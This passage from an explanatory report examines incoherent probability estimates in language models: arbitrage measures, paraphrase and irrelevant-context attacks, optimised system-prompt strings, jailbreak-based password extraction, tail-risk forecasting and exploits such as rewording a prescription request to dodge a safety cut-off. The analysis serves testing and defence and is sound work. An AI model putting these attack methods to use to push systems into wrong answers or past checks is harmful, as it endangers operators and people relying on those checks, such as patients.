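Both tests allowed one rewording per case, and nobody tried to make that rewording more damaging. Choosing the right fact was enough to produce the difference. A searcher who also tried many rewordings of that fact could only do better.

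Only 7% of "violation" verdicts changed the other way. Fluri and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a strong bias towards predicting violations. The weakness is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who wants the classifier to predict a violation, so an applicant's lawyer could exploit it far more easily than a government's.

These figures count changed verdicts and, like the violation rate that Filbry and colleagues used, ignore how far the estimates moved.

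### Betting across formats

Neither experiment measured the arbitrage profit of a chatbot. Dragonevskiy did so in September 2026 with four small open models: Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

He wrote 600 question sets about invented characters and real facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. The main checks covered negation, paraphrase, "A and B" statements and chains of comparisons (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). Each question appeared in three formats: a Russian question with a yes-or-no answer, an English one with a true-or-false answer, and a numbered choice in Russian. He read the probabilities from the weight the model gave to each possible first word of its answer.

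Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote down that he would abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. It was, and by a wide margin for the two larger Qwen models. He accepted this result for the measure he had chosen, then searched the data for incoherence that a median would miss.

The pre-registered measure covered only bets within a single format. He then added *cross-wording bets*, in which the bettor buys at one wording's price and sells at the other's, as in the India–Pakistan example. Here the two wordings were the Russian yes-or-no format and the English true-or-false format.

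| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit within a format | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Share of propositions above 0.25 across formats | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means the two answers were more than 50 percentage points apart. The smallest model gave answers this far apart on a quarter of the propositions. The largest did so on 13.3% of them, and those propositions account for at least half of its mean profit.

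The first two rows differ partly because one reports a median and the other a mean. The median also pools negation checks with checks on paraphrases and "A and B" statements, which an overconfident model passes easily. On negation alone, the smallest model's median profit was 0.472 (out of a maximum of 0.5) in the Russian yes-or-no format and 0.165 in the English one.

The 7-billion-parameter model was also much worse on some subjects than on others. The median profit from negation and paraphrase bets against it was zero for questions about capitals and people's ages, 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. An attacker who knew this would ask about rivers. An attacker who didn't could pick 20 similar propositions at random and ask each in both formats, for a total of 40 questions. Since 13.3% of propositions had a contradiction above 0.25, the attacker would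 find at least one that large about 94% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it may look in the table. Dragonevskiy analysed the cross-format bets after seeing the data, and he labels the analysis post hoc. His paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and his pre-registration consisted of dated files in his own project folder. The two formats differ in both language and the form of the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

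A search for the largest contradictions also tends to find the largest measurement errors, so the worst cases need checking by hand. In the first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that the software could not distinguish from the start of the Russian word for "true". This reversed some answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. He later set aside the numbered-choice format because its results barely correlated with those of the other two formats. His filter for unusable answers had missed both faults, and he noticed them because the cross-format bets were suspiciously profitable.

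### Trying several paraphrases

An attacker who can't find a topic the model is weak on can keep rewording the same question. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. They rewarded it for rewording a factual question so that a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered it wrongly. It received no reward if a third model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that the new question differed in meaning from the original.

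The researchers then tried the paraphrases on other systems, using only questions that each system had answered correctly in the original wording. On a set of simple factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 9.9% incorrectly after one paraphrase. With five paraphrases of each question, it answered at least one version incorrectly for 26.0% of the questions. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, that figure would be about 41%. The lower observed rate suggests that GPT-5 gets some questions wrong under many wordings and others under almost none.

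The special training gave an attacker little advantage over using an ordinary large model. On another set of questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target, five paraphrases from the trained model produced at least one error for 85.8% of questions. DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger but had no such training, reached 84.5% with the same instructions. With one attempt per question, DeepSeek-V3 did better than the trained model.

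Yu and colleagues counted wrong answers and did not ask for probabilities, so their results can't be converted into arbitrage profit. Some of those wrong answers may come from paraphrases that changed the question. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the trained model's single paraphrases as equivalent to the original, and human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. The reward makes this worse, because a paraphrase that subtly changes the question without the judge noticing is a very good way to get a wrong answer.

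### Adding irrelevant context

An attacker can also leave the question alone and change the text around it. The notes that Andrews and Sarkar added to their share-price questions are a mild form of this. They wrote seven in advance and tried each on GPT-OSS-120B. Besides the remark about coffee, there was one about the user's phone battery being at 70%. Others described the user as optimistic, scared about the share, fond of gambling, or having 10% of their savings in the company. In the last, the user admitted that they knew little about forecasting but said they had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

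Andrews and Sarkar list statistically significant increases in incoherence for six of the seven notes, including even those about the coffee and the phone battery. The exception is the gambling note. The notes about the gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects.

The largest increases were roughly tenfold, but they started from a very low level. Ten times the usual mean of 0.002 is 0.02, the profit from two answers to the same question that differ by 4 percentage points. The search was also very small. It picked the most harmful of seven prepared notes, whereas an attacker could write thousands and choose from those.

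In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes to a model's input that would lower the confidence it states in its own answer. Some of their attacks replaced words with synonyms or added typing errors. Another used a genetic algorithm to find a string of words to append to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answer as well. The main targets were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have since surpassed.

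Finding a string of this kind takes many queries, but the same string then works on many questions. An attacker who can edit the system prompt therefore needs to search only once to alter the answers that every later user receives.

The same fall in confidence can produce different arbitrage profits. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answer A, and an attack lowers this to 60%. The profit is 0.15. If the attack instead makes the model 60% confident in a rival answer B, stated confidence falls by the same amount, but the contradiction is worse because at most one of the answers can be right and their probabilities add up to 150%. The profit is then 0.25.

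### When new context is evidence

A model should change its answer in response to some changes in context. An attacker can exploit this by planting false evidence, such as an invented news report in a document the model reads. Being misled by such evidence is a different fault from incoherence, even when the attacker benefits in the same way.

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a port will close this week and an 80% chance that it will stay open. After reading a fake report of a strike, the model changes these to 70% and 30%. The report has misled the model, but each pair of answers is coherent because it adds up to 100%. The attacker can still make a certain profit by buying a $1 bet on closure from the model for 20 cents before planting the report and selling it back for 70 cents afterwards. A guaranteed profit therefore proves incoherence only if the model had the same information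 when it priced every bet. A model that passed every consistency check could also still believe the fake report.

The notes about coffee and phone batteries have no bearing on a share price, but a user's optimism about a company might, as Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge, because the user may have a reason for it. Their measure largely avoids this problem because all 14 questions in a trial carried the same note. Whatever the note implies about the share, one probability distribution should still fit all the answers.

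The note about a gut feeling is an exception, because "the probability" in its wording means the probability of whichever event that conversation is about. So in one conversation the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the return will fall in a certain range, and in another a 70% chance that it won't. A model that gives any weight to the user's opinion will raise both answers. If it adopted the user's figure, it would give 70% to each of the four separate ranges, and the arbitrage profit would be 0.45. This note had one of the two largest effects, but it is the weakest evidence of incoherence among the seven.

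The same issue arises with wording, because the style of a question can be evidence about how the text will continue. Dragonevskiy shows this with a simple model of training. Suppose an AI learns from equal amounts of text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. An AI that has learned to predict these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is informal.

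Both figures are correct predictions of what the authors would write, but they contradict each other as answers to a user, because the user's choice of style doesn't affect whether the claim is true. The 20-point gap gives an arbitrage profit of 0.10. Dragonevskiy's theorem states the profit as the whole gap because it counts a full contract on each side of the bet. More data would not close the gap, because this kind of training never compares the answers to the two versions of the question.

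This could explain why the models he tested were more coherent within a format than across formats. But he cautions that matching a theorem to a pattern already found in the data does not test the theorem.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences between prompts should not change the answer. In Dragonevskiy's account, the system's operator lists which wordings are equivalent. An attacker's bet across two wordings then exposes incoherence only if the pair is on that list or clearly belongs there.

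### What the searchers chose and what they could see

The experiments differ in what the searcher was free to choose and in how much of the system the searcher could see.

| Experiment | What the searcher chose | What the searcher could see | Random test, or simplest version | Directed or wider test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, chess | The position | Ratings | 0.01% of positions differ by more than 0.75 | 0.08% to 0.2% |
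| Fluri and colleagues, human rights | The fact to reword | Internal weights | Verdicts change only near 50% | Half of "no violation" verdicts change |
| Dragonevskiy | The pair of formats to bet across | Probabilities of answer words | Median profit of 0.024 or less | Mean profit of 0.021 to 0.151 |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 | The wording | Answers | 9.9% wrong after one paraphrase | 26.0% wrong after at least one of five |
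| Andrews and Sarkar | One of seven notes | Stated probabilities | Mean profit of 0.002 | Up to roughly ten times as high |
| Obadinma and Zhu | The wording, or text in the system prompt | Stated confidence | Normal confidence | Up to 30% lower |

Only the two experiments by Fluri and colleagues isolate the effect of directing the search. In each, the random and directed tests had the same number of attempts, so the difference in results came from choosing better attempts. The test with five paraphrases involved five times as many attempts as the test with one. In this experiment, Dragonevskiy allowed the bettor a wider range of bets and calculated the profit on every proposition, which involved no search.

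The tasks in the table are too different to show how much internal access helps. In principle it can't hurt, since a searcher can ignore it, but it is available only for systems whose weights the searcher can obtain. Anyone can download and inspect an open model such as GPT-OSS-120B, while companies that sell access to closed models usually reveal only the output. The chess result shows that output alone can be enough to guide a search if it is a number. A rating that changes by 0.3 instead of 0.2 shows that the search is getting closer, while a "yes" or "no" gives much less information.

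A search also finds only what it aims for. Yu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, and Obadinma and Zhu rewarded low confidence. Neither search tried to maximise arbitrage profit, so neither gives a found worst case to set beside the averages from random testing. (In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to pick profitable bets from a prepared list, but it did not write new questions.)

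The choice of models also limits these results. Apart from GPT-5, which was tested only with the paraphrases, the targets were small, old or not chatbots. Andrews and Sarkar did not try the irrelevant notes on the newer models in their main test.

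## Can the worst case be known from tests?

If a search finds a large contradiction, the worst case must be at least that bad, but finding nothing proves much less because a better search might have succeeded. To put an upper limit on the worst case, testers can either use statistics to draw conclusions about questions they did not ask, or restrict themselves to a fixed list of questions and check every possible bet on it.

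### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose a fraction ε of all question sets contain a serious contradiction. A tester who draws n sets at random has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of finding none, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/ε. To say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 set in 10,000 contains a serious contradiction, the tester therefore needs to draw about 30,000 sets and find none.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker who tries 100,000 question sets at random has a 99.995% chance of finding a fault of that frequency. The attacker's chance falls below 5% only if the fault is rarer than about 1 in 2 million, and a tester would need about 5.8 million clean results to establish that. In general, the tester needs about 58 times as many tries as the attacker, even when the attacker picks questions at random.

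Tests for incoherence are also slow, because each question set takes several queries. Andrews and Sarkar used sets of 14 share-price events, so 30,000 sets would take 420,000 queries, more than the 365,100 answers they collected from fifteen models across all their experiments. For GPT-OSS-120B, their published figures imply that none of the 100 combinations of share and date had a profit above 0.08. Even if those combinations were independent draws, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such cases exceed that level.

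Popular models answer far more queries than anyone can test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model will produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. To be 95% confident that the probability is below 10⁻⁹, a tester would need about 3 billion results with no failures.

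A clean test result is even weaker evidence when the model's answers vary by chance. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Similarly, a model may pass a consistency check once and fail it on a later try, though this matters less for a model such as GPT-OSS-120B that nearly always repeats its answer.

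Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to make such estimates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful responses become more common, and sample from the altered model. They weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to only one wording of a prompt, while harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

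### Forecasting the worst query

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a query came to causing a fault, and some queries come much closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures. For each test query they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's response shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. They want to find Q(n), the value of p that only one query in n exceeds, because the worst of n queries should have a p close to Q(n).

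They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the upper tail is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(log n + b)/a, the forecast score for the worst of n queries. −log Q(n) plotted against n is then a straight line on logarithmic axes.

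The exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that nobody sees the behaviour in a test of 1,000 queries, but one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extrapolating gives exponents of 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

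Extreme value theory allows other tail shapes. Jones and colleagues justify the one they use partly by analogy with how a model's error falls with longer training, so the case for their method rests mainly on how well it predicts.

In their main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured the probability that each of four Claude models from 2024 would respond with a specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

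The forecasts missed the true worst probability by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

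Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

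### When an attacker optimises the queries

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Such an attacker does not draw from the source that the tester sampled, so forecasts based on the number n no longer apply. A search algorithm might need only a few hundred attempts to find a query that random sampling would produce once in a trillion draws.

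In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested what happens when a test set lacks the most dangerous kind of query. They told Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, to keep a password secret, and then tried to extract it. Most of their prompts followed ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% ended in text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the straight line used for the forecast described only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low.

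Schwarzer and Niekum designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but they found the same error with prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

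A better formula can't predict the worst case if common queries carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. They propose retraining the model so that its worst scores fall on the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, but the training prompts included the same kinds of attack as the final test.

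Jones and colleagues built their method for rare behaviours, and it doesn't transfer easily to incoherence. A tester could define the behaviour as "gives two answers at least 40 points apart" and estimate its probability by repeating the questions. But if a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, that probability will be close to 0 or 1 for almost every question set, leaving no gradual trend to extrapolate. The tester could instead extrapolate the arbitrage profit, but the profit has a maximum, such as 0.5 for two wordings of one event, which a straight-line extrapolation would eventually exceed.

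Incoherence can also be concentrated in a few topics, as Dragonevskiy found with Qwen2.5-7B and the lengths of rivers. A test sample that happened to omit rivers would give a reassuring forecast, however carefully the tester fitted the line.

### Checking every bet on a fixed list

The linear program that calculates arbitrage profit has no sampling error because it covers every possible bet on a fixed list of events. However, its result applies only to that list, and adding events can raise the profit but never lower it.

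Andrews and Sarkar measured how much the arbitrage profit rises when joint events are added. On each of their 50 dates, they showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two shares. Their questions covered 14 events for each share, as in their main test, and 16 joint events, such as both shares falling by more than one standard deviation. Adding the joint events to the two separate lists raised the mean arbitrage profit by 0.0024 (95% confidence interval 0.0020 to 0.0030). The whole mean profit in the main test was 0.0021. Part of the incoherence came from the prompt itself, because the model was less coherent about a single share when the prompt also contained data on another.

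They found a similar effect when they asked about several trading days. Questions that linked the days raised the profit above that from questions about each day alone. Forecasts over different numbers of days are harder to compare, because the introduction to each prompt mentioned the period, which changed the answers. The model was significantly more coherent about the next day when the introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

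A longer list could raise the profit by giving the bettor more prices to choose from. To separate this from the effect of logical links, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length, each with four events about one share and four joint events. In the linked lists, the joint events covered every way in which one of the single events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the dispersed lists, the joint events belonged to different single events, so no such sum applied. The profit was higher for the linked lists, by 0.00097 in this test and by 0.0021 in the equivalent test with two days, so the links matter as well as the number of questions.

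Even the longer lists covered very few of the events someone could ask about. Four ranges for each of two shares give 16 joint outcomes, which can be combined into 65,534 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked about 44. With one share over four days, there are 256 outcomes and about 10⁷⁷ events. A coherent model's answers to the 16 joint outcomes would determine its answers to all 65,534 events, but an incoherent model may contradict itself on any of the others.

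### Why no one can check everything

The number of possible outcomes doubles with each additional yes-or-no event that is logically independent of the rest, so 50 such events have about 10¹⁵ outcomes. Listing them all would take a program too much time and memory.

Software can often avoid the full list, but no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent is *NP-complete*, a result that Dragonevskiy credits to Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1988) and Pitowsky (1991). A computer can quickly verify a solution to a problem of this kind, but most computer scientists believe no algorithm can always find one quickly.

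A general test of coherence would have to solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Suppose a model gives a probability of 100% to each statement on a long list, and the statements are built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". The answers are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding whether they can is exactly this problem. If n probabilities are coherent, though, a distribution over at most n + 1 outcomes can always prove it, and this proof is short enough to check.

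Dragonevskiy's answer is to limit the bettor, who at level k may combine at most k statements, which a logical rule must connect. Level 2 covers an event and its negation, or two wordings of one event. Level 3 adds "A and B" statements and chains of comparisons. The maximum profit never falls as k increases, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when k equals the number of statements.

For a fixed k, a computer can check every permitted combination in a reasonable time. A list of 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and checking each one takes only a small linear program. But the work grows quickly with k, since there are about 41 billion groups of four.

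Passing at one level does not guarantee passing at the next. Suppose exactly one of four lottery tickets must win, and a model gives each ticket a 0% chance. Any three of these answers are coherent, because those three tickets could all lose, so a bettor at level 3 cannot guarantee a profit. A bettor who can use all four answers can buy a quarter of a contract on each ticket at a price of zero and is certain to collect 0.25. With ten tickets, the model passes at level 9, but a bettor who can use all ten answers is certain to collect 0.10.

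A complete check also needs a complete list of equivalent wordings, and an attacker who can type anything may use one that is not on the list.

### A standard for reasoners with limited time

No real reasoner can be perfectly coherent, because that requires knowing every logical fact. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is a logical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Someone who has calculated the digit can run a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't.

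*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. In its setup, a reasoner posts updated prices for logical statements every day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at those prices. It is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

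The researchers prove that such a reasoner exists and that its prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They use similar arguments to prove that the final prices are coherent.

Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. If a program will print either 0 or 1, a reasoner could give both results a probability of 100% until the program finishes, correct itself afterwards, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors do better because they learn any pattern that an efficient program can generate, often long before the proofs are found. But nobody has a useful bound on how long the learning takes. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list poor convergence bounds and inefficient use of resources among the drawbacks of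 their algorithm. In the original paper, they call it "ultimately impractical".

No finite test can establish that a reasoner is a logical inductor, because changing its prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is one. It could quote absurd prices for a thousand years and still qualify, and an attacker could make a large profit in that time.

A language model that never changes fails the standard if it has even one lasting contradiction that an efficient trader can find. If Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answers to the two India–Pakistan questions every day, a trader could collect 7 cents a day forever.

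### What a tester can claim

The methods support different kinds of claim, and each claim has its own weak point.

| Method | What a tester can claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| n clean random tests | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/n of question sets from this source have the fault | How bad the remaining faults are, and how often they occur in questions from elsewhere |
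| Extreme-value forecast | An estimate of the worst among a stated number of queries from this source | Rare kinds of query missing from the test, and queries that an attacker optimises |
| Directed search | A lower bound: the worst case is at least this bad | How much worse it could be |
| Linear program on a fixed list | The exact largest profit for the recorded answers | Other questions, other wordings and later answers |
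| Check at level k | A guarantee against bets on up to k connected statements from the list | Bets that combine more statements |
| Proof that a reasoner is a logical inductor | No efficient trader can profit without limit | How much a trader can win by any given date |

A forecast and a lower bound can differ widely and both be correct. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation may find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, and may miss real failures by searching in the wrong place. If a system's users have no reason to look for contradictions, the forecast is more relevant. If someone stands to gain from a contradiction, a single one that a search has found and a person has checked matters more than any number of random tests that found none.

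A guarantee is possible when an operator controls all of the model's input. If a system asks only 500 questions, each in one wording and with fixed background information, the operator can record the answers, check them for contradictions as far as computing power allows, and reuse them so that they never change. A chatbot that accepts free text has no fixed list of questions. Without assumptions, the only upper limit on the arbitrage profit from its answers to two wordings of the same event is the maximum possible, 0.5.

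## What can an attacker do with two beliefs that conflict?

An attacker who has found two conflicting answers can use them in two ways. If the model sets prices, the attacker can bet against both answers at once and keep the difference, so the profit grows with the gap between them. If the model's answer triggers an action, the attacker can submit whichever wording leads to the action they want. This can work even when the gap is tiny, as long as the two answers lead to different actions.

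### Betting against both answers

Suppose a betting firm lets Gemini 2.5 Pro set the price of contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the firm buys and sells at that price. Filbry and colleagues got answers of 3% and 10% to their two India–Pakistan questions, which describe the same event. An attacker could ask the first question and buy 1,000 contracts for $30, then ask the second in a new conversation and sell the firm 1,000 contracts for $100. The payouts cancel, so the attacker keeps $70 whatever happens. The attacker needs no opinion about India and Pakistan and only has to know that the two questions are equivalent and that the firm has priced them differently.

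If the prices never change, the attacker can repeat the trades until the firm notices or runs out of money. The amount the attacker must bet to make a given profit depends on the model. At the mean profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured for GPT-OSS-120B, an attacker who staked the same amount on each question set would need to bet about $484,000 to make $1,000, and a 0.25% fee would turn the average profit into a loss. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model they tested, the attacker would need to bet only about $5,000 to make $1,000.

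Trading firms usually sell at a higher price than they buy. Suppose the betting firm sells at 4 cents above the model's answer and buys at 4 cents below it. The attacker then pays 7 cents under the first wording and receives 6 under the second, losing 1 cent. Dragonevskiy restates the general condition, which he credits to Walley (1991): no one can guarantee a profit if some coherent set of probabilities fits between all the buying and selling prices. For the India–Pakistan answers, the margin must be at least 3.5 cents on each side, equal to the arbitrage profit. With that margin, an honest customer would pay 6.5 cents for a contract that the model values at 3.

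### Betting on a forecast that will change

An attacker can also bet against a model whose forecast today differs from the average forecast it expects to give after seeing the next data. Reason and colleagues calculated how much such a forecaster can be made to lose, whatever happens.

Suppose a firm's model gives a building project a 70% chance of finishing on time. An inspection report is due tomorrow, and the model assigns a 50% chance each to a good report and a bad one. It will raise its forecast to 80% if the report is good and lower it to 20% if the report is bad. The average of those two forecasts is 50%, 20 points below today's.

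The firm has $120 and trades at whatever price the model estimates is fair. The attacker sells the firm contracts on the project today and buys the same number back tomorrow. Tomorrow's price is uncertain, so today the attacker also buys a promise that the firm will pay the attacker that price.

| When | What the firm does | Firm's cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Buys 100 contracts, each paying $1 if the project finishes on time, for $70 | $50 |
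| Today | Sells a promise to pay tomorrow's price of 100 contracts, for $50 | $100 |
| Tomorrow | Pays $80 or $20 on the promise, and sells 100 contracts for the same amount | $100 |
| At the deadline | Receives $100 and pays $100 if the project is on time, and otherwise neither | $100 |

The firm has lost $20, a sixth of its money, although the model considered every price fair at the time.

Reason and colleagues prove that a sixth is the most that anyone can be certain of taking in this case. Let D be the *total variation distance* between the current forecast and the expected later one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here D is 0.2. The maximum sure loss, as a share of initial wealth, is

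D / (1 + D).

This limit depends on the rule that, at every stage, the firm's cash must cover the most it could owe on contracts it has sold, without counting what it might receive on contracts it has bought. In the example, the firm has $100 after tomorrow's trades and may owe $100, so larger trades would break the rule.

In the proof, every trade is fair according to the forecast at the time, so a guaranteed loss L can come only from contracts whose value differs between the current forecast and the expected later forecast. That difference is at most D times the range of possible payoffs from today's contracts on the project. The same liability rule limits that range to 1 − L, the share of its wealth that the firm has left. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula above.

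D can't exceed 1, so the sure loss can't exceed half the firm's wealth. But this limit applies to only one forecast and one update. If the same 20-point inconsistency came up at ten successive updates, and the attacker took the maximum each time, the firm would have about 16% of its money left.

Reason and colleagues explain that a limited number of simulated updates can't give an unbiased estimate of D, so their incoherence ratio uses a different distance, which gives only a lower bound on the sure loss. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that the possible loss is small.

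### Choosing the answer the system acts on

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check new prescriptions. The model reads the request and the patient's other medicines, and estimates the chance of a serious drug interaction. If the estimate is 2% or more, software holds the prescription for a pharmacist. Otherwise it releases the drug.

A patient who misuses a drug, or a clinic paid for each prescription it fills, might want a prescription released without review. If they list the patient's medicines by generic name, the model gives 3% and the software holds the prescription. Listing the same medicines by brand name lowers the model's figure to 1.2%, and the software releases the prescription.

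The attacker has not made a bet or lied. Unlike with planted false evidence, checking the facts in the request would reveal nothing, because both lists are accurate. The record of the second request also looks normal on its own. If the hospital asked for the chance of no serious interaction in the same wording, the model might well answer 98.8%, which is coherent with 1.2%.

This contradiction would count as minor on measures of incoherence. The arbitrage profit is 0.009, less than a cent per dollar staked. It scores about 0.004 on the logarithmic-market measure that Paleka and colleagues used, well below the 0.01 limit for passing their check. But the attacker cares whether the two answers fall on opposite sides of the *decision cut-off*, the probability at which the system changes its action.

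| Answers under two wordings | Arbitrage profit | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 0.25 | Holds the prescription both times |
| 3% and 1.2% | 0.009 | Holds it under one wording and releases it under the other |
| 2.1% and 1.9% | 0.001 | Holds it under one wording and releases it under the other |

The largest contradiction in the table is useless to this attacker, although a bettor would much prefer it. The range of cases the attacker can exploit depends on how far a rewording moves the model's answer. Using brand names lowers the answer from 3% to 1.2%, which divides the odds by about 2.5. If brand names had the same effect on every request, the attacker could get any prescription released that the model would otherwise score between 2% and just under 5%.

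Reason and colleagues say a model has *action coherence* if removing the inconsistency wouldn't change its decision. They point out that the size of an inconsistency doesn't determine its effect on a choice between options. An error that is nearly the same for every option barely affects which one comes first. Suppose the hospital sent the 20 riskiest prescriptions each day to a pharmacist instead of using a fixed cut-off. A wording that lowered every score equally wouldn't change which prescriptions were sent, but an attacker who reworded only their own request could still move it out of the top 20.

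Whether the patient comes to harm also depends on which answer is closer to the truth. If the real risk is 1.2%, the attacker has avoided an unnecessary review, but if it is 3% or higher, a dangerous prescription has gone out unchecked. Reason and colleagues found something similar in their simulations of data collection, where the harm from an inconsistent decision depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

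### Changing the decision without changing the belief

In the hospital example, software compares the model's number with a fixed cut-off. In some systems the model also makes the decision, and its effective cut-off may then depend on wording. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on three tasks. One task, based on 500 cases from a US health survey, was to decide which patients to screen for chronic kidney disease.

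The researchers expressed the same rule in three forms. One told the model to recommend a test if the chance of disease was above 20%. Another described a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. The third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. All three imply a cut-off of 20% for anyone who maximises the expected result. The researchers inferred each model's underlying estimate of the risk, and the cut-off it actually used, from its answers and decisions.

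In the weaker models, the cut-off depended on the form of the rule. It was often higher for bets, so the model needed more evidence before it would act. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which cut-offs are shown. Smolin and Wilder mention that caution about bets could reflect risk aversion, which isn't necessarily irrational.

An attacker usually can't rewrite the rule, because the operator sets it. The researchers used a fixed set of prompts and didn't search for the most harmful wording, so the result for the strongest model is weak evidence of what a determined attacker would find.

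Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker may not need to change the wording. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An attacker who submits the same request again may therefore get a different answer. If one answer in five fell below the hospital's cut-off, an attacker who tried five times would have a 67% chance of getting the prescription released.

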